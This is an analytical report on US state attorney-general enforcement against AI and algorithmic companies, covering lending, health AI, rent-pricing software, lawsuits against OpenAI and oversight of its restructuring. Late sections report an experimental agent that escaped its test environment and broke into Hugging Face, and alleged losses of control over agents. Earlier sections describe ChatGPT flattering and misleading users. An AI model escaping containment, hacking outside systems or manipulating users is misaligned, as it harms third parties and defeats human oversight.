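Earnest checks its own compliance, though it may hire an outside reviewer. It had up to 330 days to review its practices, fix any problems and report to the attorney general, and must then send annual reports for three years. The attorney general can ask for the underlying data, but only for Massachusetts consumers.

Borrowers in other states probably benefit anyway. The testing requirement and the ban on college variables are not limited to Massachusetts, and Earnest has little reason to maintain a separate model for one state. But only Massachusetts could enforce the agreement if Earnest broke it.

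The settlement's main weakness is that it came so late. Earnest had dropped the college default rate almost eight years earlier and the immigration rule two years earlier, so the new testing matters more than either ban. The ban on college variables may also hurt some borrowers. If a college's default rate helps predict who will repay, a lender that ignores it will price some loans less accurately and may charge other borrowers more. The agreement does not include the size of the racial gap or how well the variable predicted default, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ban does more good than harm.

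A federal case could have done more for past applicants. The CFPB can examine private student lenders of any size, so it could have compared Earnest's decisions nationwide and sought refunds in every state. By July 2025 it was unlikely to bring such a case on a disparate-impact theory, although it could still have challenged the inaccurate rejection letters. Massachusetts needed few people for its case. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) credits two lawyers, a paralegal and an investigator.

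### Pieces and the one-in-100,000 error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells generative AI that summarises patients' charts and drafts clinical notes. At least four Texas hospitals had received the software, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. Generative AI sometimes invents facts, which developers call hallucination, and an invented diagnosis or drug could hurt a patient. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company also claimed a "critical" rate below 0.001%, the same figure as a percentage.

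The Texas Attorney General's Office investigated and concluded that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. It did not publish an error rate of its own, so the public still does not know how often the software made serious mistakes.

Pieces would have needed a great deal of evidence to support its claim. If the rate refers to errors per summary, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. At exactly that rate, the chance of finding no severe errors in 300,000 summaries is about 5%. Reviewers would also have to agree on what counts as severe. A state can ask the company for its evidence and check whether that evidence supports the advertisement, without running such a study itself.

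In September 2024 Pieces signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, a formal promise to the state about its future conduct. It paid nothing and denied wrongdoing, and Healthcare Dive reports it stood by its error rate. Holland & Knight (2024) describes the main requirement as clear and conspicuous disclosures about Pieces' accuracy metrics. Pieces also agreed to make sure hospital staff understand how far they should rely on the software.

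Without a fine, the settlement is a weak deterrent, since a company that exaggerates its product's accuracy risks little beyond bad publicity. But under section 17.58 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, breaking this kind of assurance counts as evidence of a violation unless the company can rebut it, which would give Texas an advantage in any second case. The state would still have to notice the breach, and the settlement seems to leave that to the attorney general's office, without an outside monitor.

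Hospitals in other states probably benefit somewhat, because a software company rarely writes different accuracy claims for each state. An FTC order would have protected them more reliably, since FTC orders usually apply nationwide and last 20 years, with fines for breaches. The FTC launched Operation AI Comply that same month, so Texas was adding to federal enforcement here rather than replacing it.

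The case also shows a limit of deception law. Texas could challenge a precise error rate because Pieces had advertised one. If a competitor sold equally unreliable software without publishing an error rate, an attorney general would have a much weaker deception claim.

### RealPage's rent-setting software

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Landlords gave it private data, such as the rents tenants had agreed to pay and when their leases would end. The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that the software used this data to help competing landlords keep rents high. Each landlord could follow recommendations that drew on competitors' data, so they could fix prices without contacting each other. The plaintiffs also said that some of the software's features limited rent cuts.

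Multifamily Dive reports that RealPage moved to dismiss the suit, arguing that the court hearing private class actions had already rejected the theory that its system was an unlawful price-fixing conspiracy. Those class actions still continued, and many have since settled.

In January 2025 the plaintiffs added several large landlords to the joint suit. The Justice Department settled with RealPage in November 2025, and the judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). The nine states by then in the suit did not join the settlement, but made separate deals with two of the landlords, Greystar and LivCor. The table compares the federal terms (U.S. Department of Justice, *Proposed Final Judgment*, 2025) with the states' terms for LivCor (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina, *Plaintiff States’ Final Consent Judgment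 and Dismissal with Prejudice re Defendant LivCor*, 2026).

| | Federal deal with RealPage | Nine states' deal with LivCor |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Whole country | Mostly the nine states |
| Other landlords' private data in setting rents | Banned, with an exception for buildings that lack data of their own | Banned |
| Other landlords' private data in training models | Allowed if at least 12 months old and not from current leases | Banned |
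| Payment | None | $7 million |
| Monitor | Three years, with access to the code | States get the federal monitor's reports on LivCor |
| Length | Seven years; the department can end it after four | Four years |

The federal deal with RealPage bans the practice at the centre of the complaint, the use of competitors' current private data to recommend rents. One critic's claim that the deal "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing" is therefore too harsh (Common Dreams, *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage*). The criticism is fairer of the training rule, which still lets a model learn from what competitors charged a year ago. But according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires RealPage to End the Sharing of Competitively Sensitive Information*, the models may not pick up geographic differences finer than a whole state,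 which should make it harder to coordinate rents within one city.

The states' training rule is stricter, but it has a large exception. LivCor may use any software that meets the terms of the federal deal with RealPage, even in the nine states. *Plaintiff States’ Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal with Prejudice re Defendant Greystar* (2025) originally set a narrower exception. Greystar's software would also have had to meet the terms of a separate deal between the states and RealPage, if they filed one by 5 January 2026. The states and RealPage were still in litigation months later, so the federal terms are enough for Greystar too. A weaker federal settlement can therefore reduce what states get from other companies, even if it doesn't preempt any state law.

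The states prepared well for a federal retreat in their agreement with LivCor. If the Justice Department decides not to seek a monitor for LivCor, or later drops the monitor, the states can ask the court for their own on the same terms, and LivCor has agreed not to oppose them. If LivCor stops sending compliance reports to the department, it must send them to the states instead. Other attorneys general could copy these terms when they sue alongside a federal agency.

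The states can join federal inspections of LivCor, but while the federal deal with LivCor is in force, the agreement gives them no right to inspect anything the Justice Department has not asked to see. They have even less access to RealPage, whose monitor reports to the Justice Department. The department generally may not share those reports outside the executive branch except in court.

### What other AGs and private lawyers obtained

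RealPage argues that its federal settlement leaves the states with no live claims against it. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that the states asked the court to reject this argument, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. The federal deal supports the states because, under its terms, it does not limit suits by AGs who have not settled. RealPage's argument is most plausible against a request for another injunction that would mostly repeat the federal one. It is weaker against civil penalties, since RealPage paid none in the federal deal.

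Other AGs sued separately. The District of Columbia filed its case in November 2023, before the Justice Department acted. It won $1.4 million from two landlords in June 2026 (Brown, 2026, *D.C. Wins $1.4 Million Settlement in RealPage Rent-Fixing Case*), and two more agreed to pay $9.3 million in September (Brown, 2026, *D.C. Landlords to Pay $9.3 Million to Settle Rent-Price Collusion Case*). Together, these payments come to about $15 for each of the District's roughly 700,000 residents. Greystar and LivCor paid the nine states $14 million in total, or about 14 cents a resident. The comparison is rough because the nine states settled only claims for penalties and injunctions, but it suggests that a small office can do well on its own.

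The District's case has been slow, however. The judge has cancelled the 29 March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*, so any verdict will come more than three years after the complaint.

Private lawyers recovered far more than any AG. Their settlements created a fund of about $360 million for renters nationwide who lived in buildings licensed to use RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that the court has approved the settlements. The fund is about 26 times what Greystar and LivCor paid the nine states.

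The private settlements also limited what AGs could recover. On 16 July 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee ruled that the AGs of the District, Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington could still seek fines and injunctions, but not money on behalf of their residents (Law360, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). The ruling prevents landlords from paying the same renters twice, which partly addresses the over-deterrence objection. But an AG who thinks a private settlement is too small may be unable to get residents more money. AGs had asked to join the settlement talks, and the judge refused, though he said he would consider their objections (Law360, *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks*).

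A renter in a state that never sued is covered by the federal limits on RealPage's software and may get a share of the private fund. The nine states' deals with Greystar and LivCor add little for that renter, because their main limits apply only within those states.

### Products that no state has examined

Nobody appears to have counted the comparable AI products that no state has examined. The United States has no public register of the models that lenders, hospitals and landlords use. AGs also tend to keep investigations confidential unless they end in a lawsuit or settlement, so outsiders cannot count the products that states have examined either.

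Even in the widely reported RealPage case, state and federal enforcers sued only some of the companies involved. Strupp reports that private plaintiffs sued about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. The joint government suit named seven landlords and property managers, according to the caption of the *Final Judgment* (2026) against Greystar from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina.

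Problems with the products that nobody has examined are probably harder to spot than those in these three cases. Pieces itself published the number that led to the case against it, and private lawyers had been suing RealPage for well over a year before the Justice Department did. Earnest is more typical of the hidden cases, because its rejection letters could conceal the reason for a decision from the applicant, who was best placed to complain. Colorado's legislature passed a statute on algorithmic discrimination to try to address such systems in advance, but most states still rely on somebody noticing a problem.

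An AG could roughly estimate how many lenders don't test for discrimination by sending civil investigative demands to a random sample of them and asking each for its latest tests. If many had none, the state would know that Earnest was not unusual. The sample would have to exclude national banks, which the *Cuomo* ruling shields from such demands.

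## The state investigation and lawsuits over ChatGPT

ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market, according to the state complaints described in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Nine states have sued its maker, OpenAI, since June 2026, and a group of 42 attorneys general has been investigating the company. No court appears to have ordered OpenAI to change anything by early December, so these cases are better evidence of how quickly states can bring cases than of what they can win.

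### From letters to lawsuits

The AGs began with warnings. In August 2025, a bipartisan coalition of 44 wrote to a dozen AI companies about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). In December, 42 AGs wrote to 13 companies. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025) describes the letter as a demand for more quality control and other safeguards, especially for vulnerable users.

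Letters like these do not bind companies, but they make it harder for a company to claim later that it did not know of a danger. In Florida, for example, a court can impose civil penalties for unfair or deceptive conduct only if the company knew or should have known it was unfair or deceptive.

Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026, and named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. On 12 June New York served OpenAI with a subpoena as part of the 42 AGs' investigation. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) lists the subpoena's demands, which include records on advertising, user engagement, health data, the treatment of minors and internal policies. OpenAI had confidentially filed for an IPO days earlier. Companies going public have to tell investors about serious legal risks, which probably gives the AGs some extra leverage.

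Eight more states sued on 14 October, the same day the FTC sent OpenAI its own demand for documents.

| Action | Who took it | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, December 2025 | 42 AGs, to 13 companies | No legal force |
| Lawsuit, 1 June 2026 | Florida | In state court; no reported ruling on a temporary injunction |
| Subpoena, 12 June 2026 | New York, in the 42 AGs' investigation | Investigation still open in mid-October |
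| Lawsuits, 14 October 2026 | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | Less than two months old |

The states moved faster against OpenAI than they had against Meta. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. Florida's suit came nine months later, and the other eight came within 14 months. The main suit against Meta came 25 months after the leak of Facebook's research. This time the attorneys general had a tested legal theory, and they did not wait to gather many internal documents.

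### Florida's legal theory

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts. Four rest on Florida's UDAP law, and the others allege ordinary and gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance.

The deception count is the simplest. Florida compares what OpenAI told the public with what the state believes to be true. The state's test for deception is much like the FTC's, and it does not require finding someone who was actually misled.

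| What OpenAI told the public | What Florida alleges |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" | ChatGPT has encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and the free version has no age check |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI tested its GPT-4o model for one week instead of months so that it could launch a day before Google's rival |
| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | ChatGPT often gives false medical, legal and tax information |
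| ChatGPT calls itself "I" and uses emotional language | It falsely presents itself as having human characteristics |

Florida also counts OpenAI's failure to warn users as a deceptive omission.

Some of these claims are stronger than others. Courts often dismiss vague praise as puffery that no reasonable buyer relies on, and the "mission" and "experts" lines may count as puffery. ChatGPT has also long shown users a notice that it can make mistakes. The claim about teenagers is more specific. The claim about testing could be the strongest, because the complaint quotes OpenAI's safety team as admitting that the process for GPT-4o was "squeezed". But Florida would still have to connect that admission to a public statement that the testing was adequate.

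The unfairness counts are about the product itself. One test that the complaint cites is essentially the FTC's, which weighs the injury to consumers against the product's benefits. Florida objects to several design choices:

- anyone can use ChatGPT without a reliable age check or a parent's consent
- it tends to agree with users and flatter them, which developers call sycophancy
- a memory feature, on by default, uses details from earlier conversations to make it seem like a friend
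- it suggests further topics, which prolongs conversations

Florida alleges that OpenAI benefits from these choices because longer conversations provide training data and lead users to subscribe. One of the state's examples is Allan Brooks, who had not finished high school. Over several weeks, ChatGPT persuaded him that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. It told him he would need the paid version to continue, and he bought it.

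The balance of harm and benefit is probably the hardest part of this claim. Millions of Floridians use ChatGPT, most of them presumably without serious harm, and a judge will hesitate to call such a useful product unfair as a whole. Florida has an easier case if it challenges one feature at a time, such as flattery, because ChatGPT could flatter users less and still write their computer code.

The alleged injuries range from addiction and cognitive decline to suicide and murder. They include the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a student killed two people and injured six after asking ChatGPT about his gun and how shootings attract attention. The evidence for cognitive decline is much weaker than the evidence about particular deaths. It consists mainly of early studies of how people write and reason with a chatbot's help.

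Nearly all the complaint's evidence comes from news articles, published research, OpenAI's own statements and private lawsuits. Using these sources helped Florida file quickly, but the state has yet to prove most of its allegations. Several of the best-documented victims, including Raine, lived outside Florida. Five of the people described in the complaint used GPT-4o, which was no longer OpenAI's newest model when Florida sued. The state will need OpenAI's internal records to show what the company knew and whether later models have the same faults.

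Florida wants an order that would stop these practices and require parental consent before OpenAI collects data from children under 13. It also seeks damages and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. The complaint alleges that tens of thousands of Florida's users are under 13. If a court found 20,000 such users and counted each as one wilful violation, the maximum fine would be $200 million. That is about 0.02% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in June, so the changes to the product matter more than the fine, as they did with Meta.

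In its claim about children's data, Florida argues that a breach of the federal children's privacy act is an unfair practice under state law. It could have sued under the federal act itself, but that would have meant notifying the FTC. Although the complaint expressly disclaims any federal claim, OpenAI moved the case to federal court. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned it to state court in September.

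The other eight states rely on their own consumer protection laws and make broadly similar allegations. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents (Levy 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

### OpenAI's reply and likely defences

OpenAI says it has parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users that many competing products lack. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards around subjects such as suicide. It told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information or productivity, and that they average under 15 minutes a day on it.

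The average is weak evidence about the teenagers in these complaints, because a small group could spend hours a day on ChatGPT without moving it much. The new safeguards are a better argument. Fortune notes that all of the eight states' allegations may date from before August. If the safeguards work, a judge has less reason to order changes, although the states could still collect penalties for past conduct. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said in October that some of the safeguards did not work as intended.

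Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) expects OpenAI to argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers as speech. This would be a serious defence to the unfairness claims, which would punish OpenAI for what the chatbot writes. It is much weaker against the deception claims, which concern OpenAI's marketing, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

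OpenAI is also likely to argue that the victims were in crisis before they used ChatGPT. That could defeat a lawsuit for damages over a particular death, but the states do not need to prove that ChatGPT caused a death to win penalties for a false safety claim.

OpenAI may also use arguments it has made in private suits over the Florida State shooting. It told a federal court that it is not liable when a criminal misuses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If the argument that ChatGPT is not a product succeeded in Florida's case, it would threaten the defective design and failure-to-warn counts. It would barely affect the UDAP counts, because Florida's UDAP law covers services as well as goods.

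Social media companies have often defended themselves with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. That defence is harder to apply to ChatGPT because OpenAI's own software writes the answers.

OpenAI has also said it wants policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". The position is self-serving but partly right. An order against OpenAI, like the Ameriquest settlement, would bind only one company, and teenagers could switch to another chatbot.

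### Why eight states filed on their own

None of the eight AGs seems to have explained publicly why they sued while the larger group was still investigating. It is also unclear whether they broke away from that group. The 42 offices do not appear to have published a list of members, and a dozen AGs did not answer when the Associated Press asked about the investigation in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026).

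Party is part of the explanation. Seven of the eight AGs are Republicans, and Arizona's is a Democrat. The investigation by 42 AGs must include both parties, because neither holds that many offices. Republicans had already organised separately in early August, when Iowa's AG, Brenna Bird, led 15 of them in a letter to OpenAI about a hacking incident, according to State AG Report's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Calling for OpenAI Transparency*. Iowa then joined the October suits, so the same network probably helped to produce them.

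The split seems more likely to be about timing than about whether ChatGPT is dangerous. New York's subpoena covers many of the same issues as the suits, and AGs from both parties signed the 2025 letters. The larger group can demand documents first and sue with better evidence, while the eight states preferred to sue now and seek the documents in court.

Elections may have influenced the timing too. Six of the eight states were due to elect an attorney general on 3 November, less than three weeks after the suits. But most other states that elect their AGs, including New York, were due to do so the same day, so the election date does not explain why these eight sued and others waited.

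The Republican suits also make it harder to argue that states are acting as a substitute for a federal government they oppose. These AGs belong to the president's party, as does Florida's AG, James Uthmeier, and the FTC was itself investigating OpenAI. Their cases suggest that states would go to court over concerns about children and chatbots under almost any administration.

### What separate suits gain and risk

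A state that sues alone gets its own judge, uses its own statute and controls its settlement. It also doesn't have to wait for dozens of other offices to agree. New Mexico did well against Meta this way, and Platformer considers that case the template for the suits against OpenAI.

Separate suits also protect the states from a single bad ruling. Each state's highest court has final authority over that state's consumer protection law, so a loss in Iowa would not bind a judge in Kansas. If each of the nine suits independently had a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 87% (1 − 0.8⁹). But the suits are not independent, because they use similar theories and much of the same evidence. If the U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers, most of the unfairness claims would probably fail together.

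The main drawback is weaker bargaining power. The eight states have about 24 million residents, roughly as many as Florida and 7% of the country. Meta settled with almost every state at once, which made redesigning its apps worthwhile. OpenAI could instead offer Montana or West Virginia a modest payment and use those terms as a benchmark for the rest.

Several courts could also give OpenAI conflicting orders. One judge might require strict identity checks while another limits the personal data OpenAI can collect for them. The states will also pay to gather much of the same evidence several times unless they share it. Florida has brought in three lawyers from the private firm Keller Postman, which eases the staff shortage but does not remove the duplication.

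Many other claimants are competing for OpenAI's attention and money. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) counts around 80 injury and state suits against the company in the United States and suggests that bankruptcy is now possible. Talk of bankruptcy seems premature when OpenAI has not lost any of the state cases, but the possibility gives an attorney general a reason not to settle last.

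### Character.AI and Grok

Kentucky sued Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters, in January 2026. Like Florida's case, Kentucky's relies on consumer protection law and alleges harm to children. Pennsylvania filed a complaint against Character.AI in May. Chat GPT Is Eating the World lists Pennsylvania among the states suing OpenAI, but it links to the Character.AI complaint.

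California moved much faster over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the start of 2026, people were using Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. California's AG announced an investigation on 14 January and two days later sent xAI a demand to stop. xAI restricted the feature that same week. ABC News mentions that European regulators were also investigating Grok, so the restriction cannot be credited to California alone.

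The harm from Grok was easier for states to act on than the harm from ChatGPT. Many of Grok's images were public, anyone could see what was wrong with them, and specific laws already covered some of them. ChatGPT's conversations are private, and an AG usually learns of a dangerous one only after a family finds it. The states also have to persuade a court that a general law on unfair practices covers the way a chatbot talks.

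### Can these suits reach rogue agents?

The complaints also describe dangers to people who never use ChatGPT. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent, a model that can carry out tasks by itself, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the Republican AGs' letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop a model from attempting risky cyber activity and had failed to check that the test environment was isolated. The agent escaped through a software vulnerability.

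The October suits also raise this subject. One refers to "cyberhacking agents", and Idaho's suit warns of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Fortune. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing its misaligned models and had found nothing comparable to the July incident.

UDAP laws are a poor fit for such an attack because they protect consumers, and Hugging Face was not harmed as a customer of ChatGPT. The states can best connect the attack to these laws by alleging deception. They say that OpenAI led the public to believe it tested its models adequately, and that the escape is evidence it did not. A court could accept that argument, but the natural remedy is a more accurate statement, so OpenAI could comply by promising less while running the same tests.

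Florida's public nuisance claim is broader because it covers harm to the public, not only to customers. But courts have been reluctant to extend nuisance law to products. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids.

The states are nevertheless asking for orders that go far beyond advertising. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 28 September Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Florida cited the Hugging Face break-in and several later incidents, including attempted hacks of US government websites. Some of the eight states want to restrict models that can improve themselves unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

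Judges will probably refuse these requests. An injunction has to tell a company clearly what it must do, and there is no agreed test for whether a model is aligned with human values. The Meta settlement avoided this problem by setting a maximum error rate for age checks. OpenAI would also object that a Florida state court should not use a consumer law to control research in California. Florida answers that OpenAI's leaders have publicly asked for limits on AI, but a company can support a rule for the whole industry without agreeing to be the only one bound by it.

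The suits could still help with dangerous agents by forcing OpenAI to produce evidence. If the claims about safety testing survive a motion to dismiss, the states can demand test results and incident reports, and question the staff who wrote them. The FTC has asked for some of the same records, but it could close its investigation without publishing anything. An attorney general with a pending lawsuit could continue, and a trial would make some of that evidence public.

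## Delaware's and California's power over OpenAI's restructuring

A charity controls OpenAI, and state attorneys general supervise charities. This gives the attorneys general of Delaware and California power over OpenAI without having to show that ChatGPT hurt or misled anyone. They used that power in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to free its business from the charity's control.

States supervise charities because hardly anyone else can. A charity has no shareholders who could sue if its directors neglect its purpose, and the people it is meant to help usually can't sue either. The Internal Revenue Service can withdraw a charity's tax exemption, but holding directors to the charity's purpose is mainly the state attorney general's job.

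### Why OpenAI needed both offices

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a commercial subsidiary to raise money. The subsidiary capped investors' profits, and the nonprofit's board controlled it.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a separate charity for causes such as health care and education.

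Delaware had authority because OpenAI was incorporated there. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, here "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California had authority because the nonprofit operates and holds assets there. The California Department of Justice's agreement with OpenAI, *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), relies on a charity statute that also covers nonprofits incorporated in other states.

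Either attorney general could have asked a court to block the deal, arguing that the directors were abandoning the mission or giving up the charity's assets for too little. Neither had a formal veto, but even a lawsuit that OpenAI eventually won could have been ruinous, because the dispute threatened a $19 billion funding deal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. In practice, OpenAI therefore needed both offices to promise not to object.

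Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, and California's, Rob Bonta, also investigated. In April 2025 more than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI employees, urged both to intervene, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*. The next month OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, a decision Jennings attributes to "engagement and prompting" by the two offices.

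The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, also got a larger share of the business. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, estimates that the stake under discussion in January 2025 was 9–19% of the company. The final stake was 26%, worth about $130 billion at a $500 billion valuation. The January range would have been worth $45–95 billion at the same valuation, so the nonprofit gained roughly $35–85 billion. The AGs probably deserve only part of the credit, since Elon Musk had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025. The nonprofit also gave up its right to all profits above the old cap, and OpenAI has not published enough information for outsiders to value that right.

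### The terms of October 2025

Jennings issued a statement of no objection on 28 October 2025, the day after California's agreement. The two offices obtained nearly the same terms.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety decisions | PBC directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | Does not clearly cover other decisions, such as lobbying |
| Model releases | The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | An unpublished 2024 document sets out some of the committee's powers |
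| Nonprofit control | The nonprofit alone appoints PBC directors, and can remove them | Shareholders can also remove some directors, by a two-thirds vote |
| Separate directors | The safety committee's chair and, within a year, one other director sit only on the nonprofit's board | All the others may sit on both boards |
| Notice to California | 21 days before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new PBC mission, a cut in its own rights or a headquarters move out of the state | No notice of model releases or safety incidents |
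| Monitoring | Senior executives meet the AG's office quarterly, and nonprofit directors twice a year | Nobody has to publish what they discuss |

California can enforce its agreement much like a contract, with disputes going to the state court in San Francisco. The agreement has no end date and cannot end without Bonta's written consent. A judge could order OpenAI to send a missing notice or restore the committee's powers, but the agreement sets no fine for violations.

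The rule on safety decisions is also part of the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and the nonprofit's directors have a legal duty to the mission. If they allow a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons, either AG could sue them for breaching that duty. Such a case would be hard to win. Courts give directors wide latitude over honest business judgments, so the AG would need evidence of the directors' reasons. Not For Private Gain sensibly recommends that the AGs require a written record of each important safety decision when it is made.

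Other terms are much weaker. OpenAI promised to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", which gives a judge almost no standard for deciding whether it has complied. The nonprofit keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may give up. Giving them up would probably count as a change of control, so California would have 21 days to go to court before the nonprofit agreed to it.

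### Were the terms too weak?

Robert Weissman of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), arguing that the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. That is slightly too strong, since the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. But staff and investors revolted and Altman was back within five days, so the episode mostly supports Weissman's point.

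Experts who spoke to CalMatters for *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) also thought that the for-profit company could end up in charge. The most obvious route is through the overlapping boards, because a director who has just approved a launch for the PBC must then be willing to stop it as a director of the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain also points to a financial incentive. The nonprofit will receive extra shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a reason to prefer speed to caution.

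Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would keep charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritize safety. Jennings described a "long and intensive negotiation" and later said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

The two sides disagreed partly because they were comparing the final terms with different baselines. The terms were far better for the public than the December 2024 plan, as Not For Private Gain accepts, but worse than the 2019 structure, in which the nonprofit managed the whole business. The AGs could have sued to preserve the old structure, but if a judge had found that the directors were acting within their discretion, the public might have got neither that structure nor the new terms. Given that risk, settling was reasonable, but the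 settlement's value depends heavily on supervision afterwards.

### What happened in the following year

The nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before its deadline for having a second director who doesn't also sit on the company's board. Nine of its 11 directors still sit on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaigners' audit of the deal's first year. The audit is less reliable on what OpenAI promised, since it treats proper staffing of the safety committee as a requirement of the California agreement, which has no such term. The missing term is a gap, because a few part-time directors can't check thousands of employees' work without staff.

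The first serious test was the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, but the agents escaped earlier, during internal testing. The committee also oversees safety during development, so the attorneys general can at least ask what the committee knew about the test environment.

Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). California sued on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). This suit is separate from the nine states' cases over ChatGPT. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI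 misled the public about its safeguards and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The complaint names both the Foundation and the PBC as defendants, but its first page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not its charity law. One likely reason is that unfair competition law allows a monetary penalty for each violation. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI must give Bonta's office "timely information about its operations" before the two hold their regular meetings. If the state's account is right, those meetings have not given it the details it needs about safety incidents.

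Much of the supervision happens in private, so outsiders cannot tell how closely either office has monitored OpenAI. In April 2026, OpenAI urged both attorneys general to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior" in trying to block the restructuring (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026)).

OpenAI's planned IPO could weaken the nonprofit further. Selling shares to the public does not by itself seem to trigger the 21-day notice, provided the nonprofit keeps its special shares and its power to appoint directors. But new shares would dilute its 26% stake, making it easier for other shareholders to reach the two-thirds vote needed to remove a director who they thought gave the mission too much weight. They can remove at most a third of the PBC's directors in any 12 months, so removing the whole board would take just over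 two years, and the nonprofit would still choose the replacements.

### The threat to leave California

In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the restructuring. OpenAI replied that it had "no plans to leave", according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025).

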